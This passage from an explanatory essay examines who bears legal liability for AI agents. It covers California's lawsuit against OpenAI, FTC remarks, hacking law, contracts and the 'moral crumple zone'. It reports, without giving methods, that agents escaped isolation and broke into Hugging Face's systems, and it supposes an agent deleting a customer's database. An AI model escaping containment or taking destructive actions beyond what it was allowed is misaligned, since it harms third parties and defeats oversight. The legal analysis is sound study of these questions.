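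Little in the California case is settled yet:

| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Did OpenAI's agents escape isolation and enter Hugging Face's systems? | OpenAI acknowledged this in August 2026 |
| Did OpenAI ignore warning signs in the preceding weeks? | California alleges that it ignored or missed them |
| Did OpenAI mislead the public about its safeguards? | California alleges this |
| Did OpenAI hold back information from state investigators? | California alleges this |
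| Did OpenAI break the law? | no court has decided |

A case can depend heavily on who holds the record, as the dispute over information in California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

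### The FTC chair's view of agents as tools

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has taken a similar position on who is responsible for agents. On 25 September 2026, he said that describing agents in human terms was an attempt to shield companies from liability. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, Ferguson compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do, in which case nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

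These were remarks at a public event, not a ruling or a new regulation. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as a spokesperson confirmed in the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). The agency has announced no findings.

Ferguson's comparison works well against the argument Air Canada tried. It helps less when an agent does something nobody asked for. OpenAI told its agents to exploit flaws in test programs, not to attack Hugging Face. To hold a company responsible for an action it did not order, a court needs another basis, such as a failure to guard against a foreseeable risk.

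Laws that require intent are harder to apply. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authority. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents. If an agent is only a tool and no person intended the break-in, perhaps nobody had the intent that the statute requires.

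Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits the system enforced. A contract calls for largely the same records. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, likewise expects responsibility to fall on the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence.

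### What a contract can contribute in court

An assume-guarantee contract can help a court decide what reasonable care required. If most suppliers of payment agents guarantee that a person will approve large refunds, a supplier that omits this step would have to explain why. A company's own promises can also count against it. California alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

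Common practice does not settle the matter, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather reports and lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand, writing for the court, held that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a necessary precaution. By the same reasoning, a court could find that all suppliers of agents assume too much about their agents' environment.

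Contracts are more useful between suppliers. Suppose the manufacturer of the photo agent pays the family €10,000. Article 14 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive allows it to seek recovery from other companies liable for the same damage, as national law provides. If the storage company had promised to report only backups that exist, the trace would show that it broke its promise. The family gets its money without having to work out which supplier was at fault, and the companies use the contract to decide who finally bears the cost.

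A contract verdict can help the injured party recover a loss from the supplier only if the technical contract is part of a legal agreement or the supplier is liable for some other reason. The legal agreement may also cap what the supplier owes, so even with a clear verdict the injured party could recover only a small part of the loss.

### When the stronger party writes the excuse

Large suppliers usually offer terms that customers can't negotiate. A model company can require its customers to check every output, restrict every permission and keep their own backups. If a small customer's agent then deletes the customer's database, the contract will probably put the loss on the customer. A court that treated the contract as the measure of reasonable care would excuse the supplier on the basis of those terms.

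The Product Liability Directive prevents this only for individuals with a covered loss. A small business depends on general rules about unfair terms. In England, for example, a company that relies on its standard terms to limit its liability must show that the limit is reasonable.

The Directive protects some small suppliers. A manufacturer can't recover from the maker of a defective software component if that maker was a micro or small enterprise and the manufacturer agreed to waive the claim. A start-up that supplies a tool to a large agent company could ask for such a waiver. The Directive has no equivalent protection for a small company that builds on a large company's model.

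Contracts can also leave an individual worker with the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, a human operator who had little control over what happened may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

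The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how this can happen. An Uber test car hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crossing. US accident investigators found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians outside crossings and that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. They also criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez had neglected a duty to watch the road, but the criminal penalty fell only on the person nearest the failure.

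If a contract for an AI agent assumes that a person will catch every error, the agent is not at fault under the contract for any harmful action that the person approves. The test for whether a contract can be satisfied is whether a component can tell from what it sees that it is meeting its guarantee, and this test applies to people too. If an approval request shows only a storage volume's identification number, a developer can't tell whether the volume holds test data or the live database, so a duty to approve only harmless deletions would fail the test.

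A fair contract would therefore require the harness company to show the approver what the action will affect, whether it can be undone and where that information came from. The deployer would have to give the approver enough time, training and authority to refuse. If either company failed, the investigator could record its breach before asking whether the approver had been careless.
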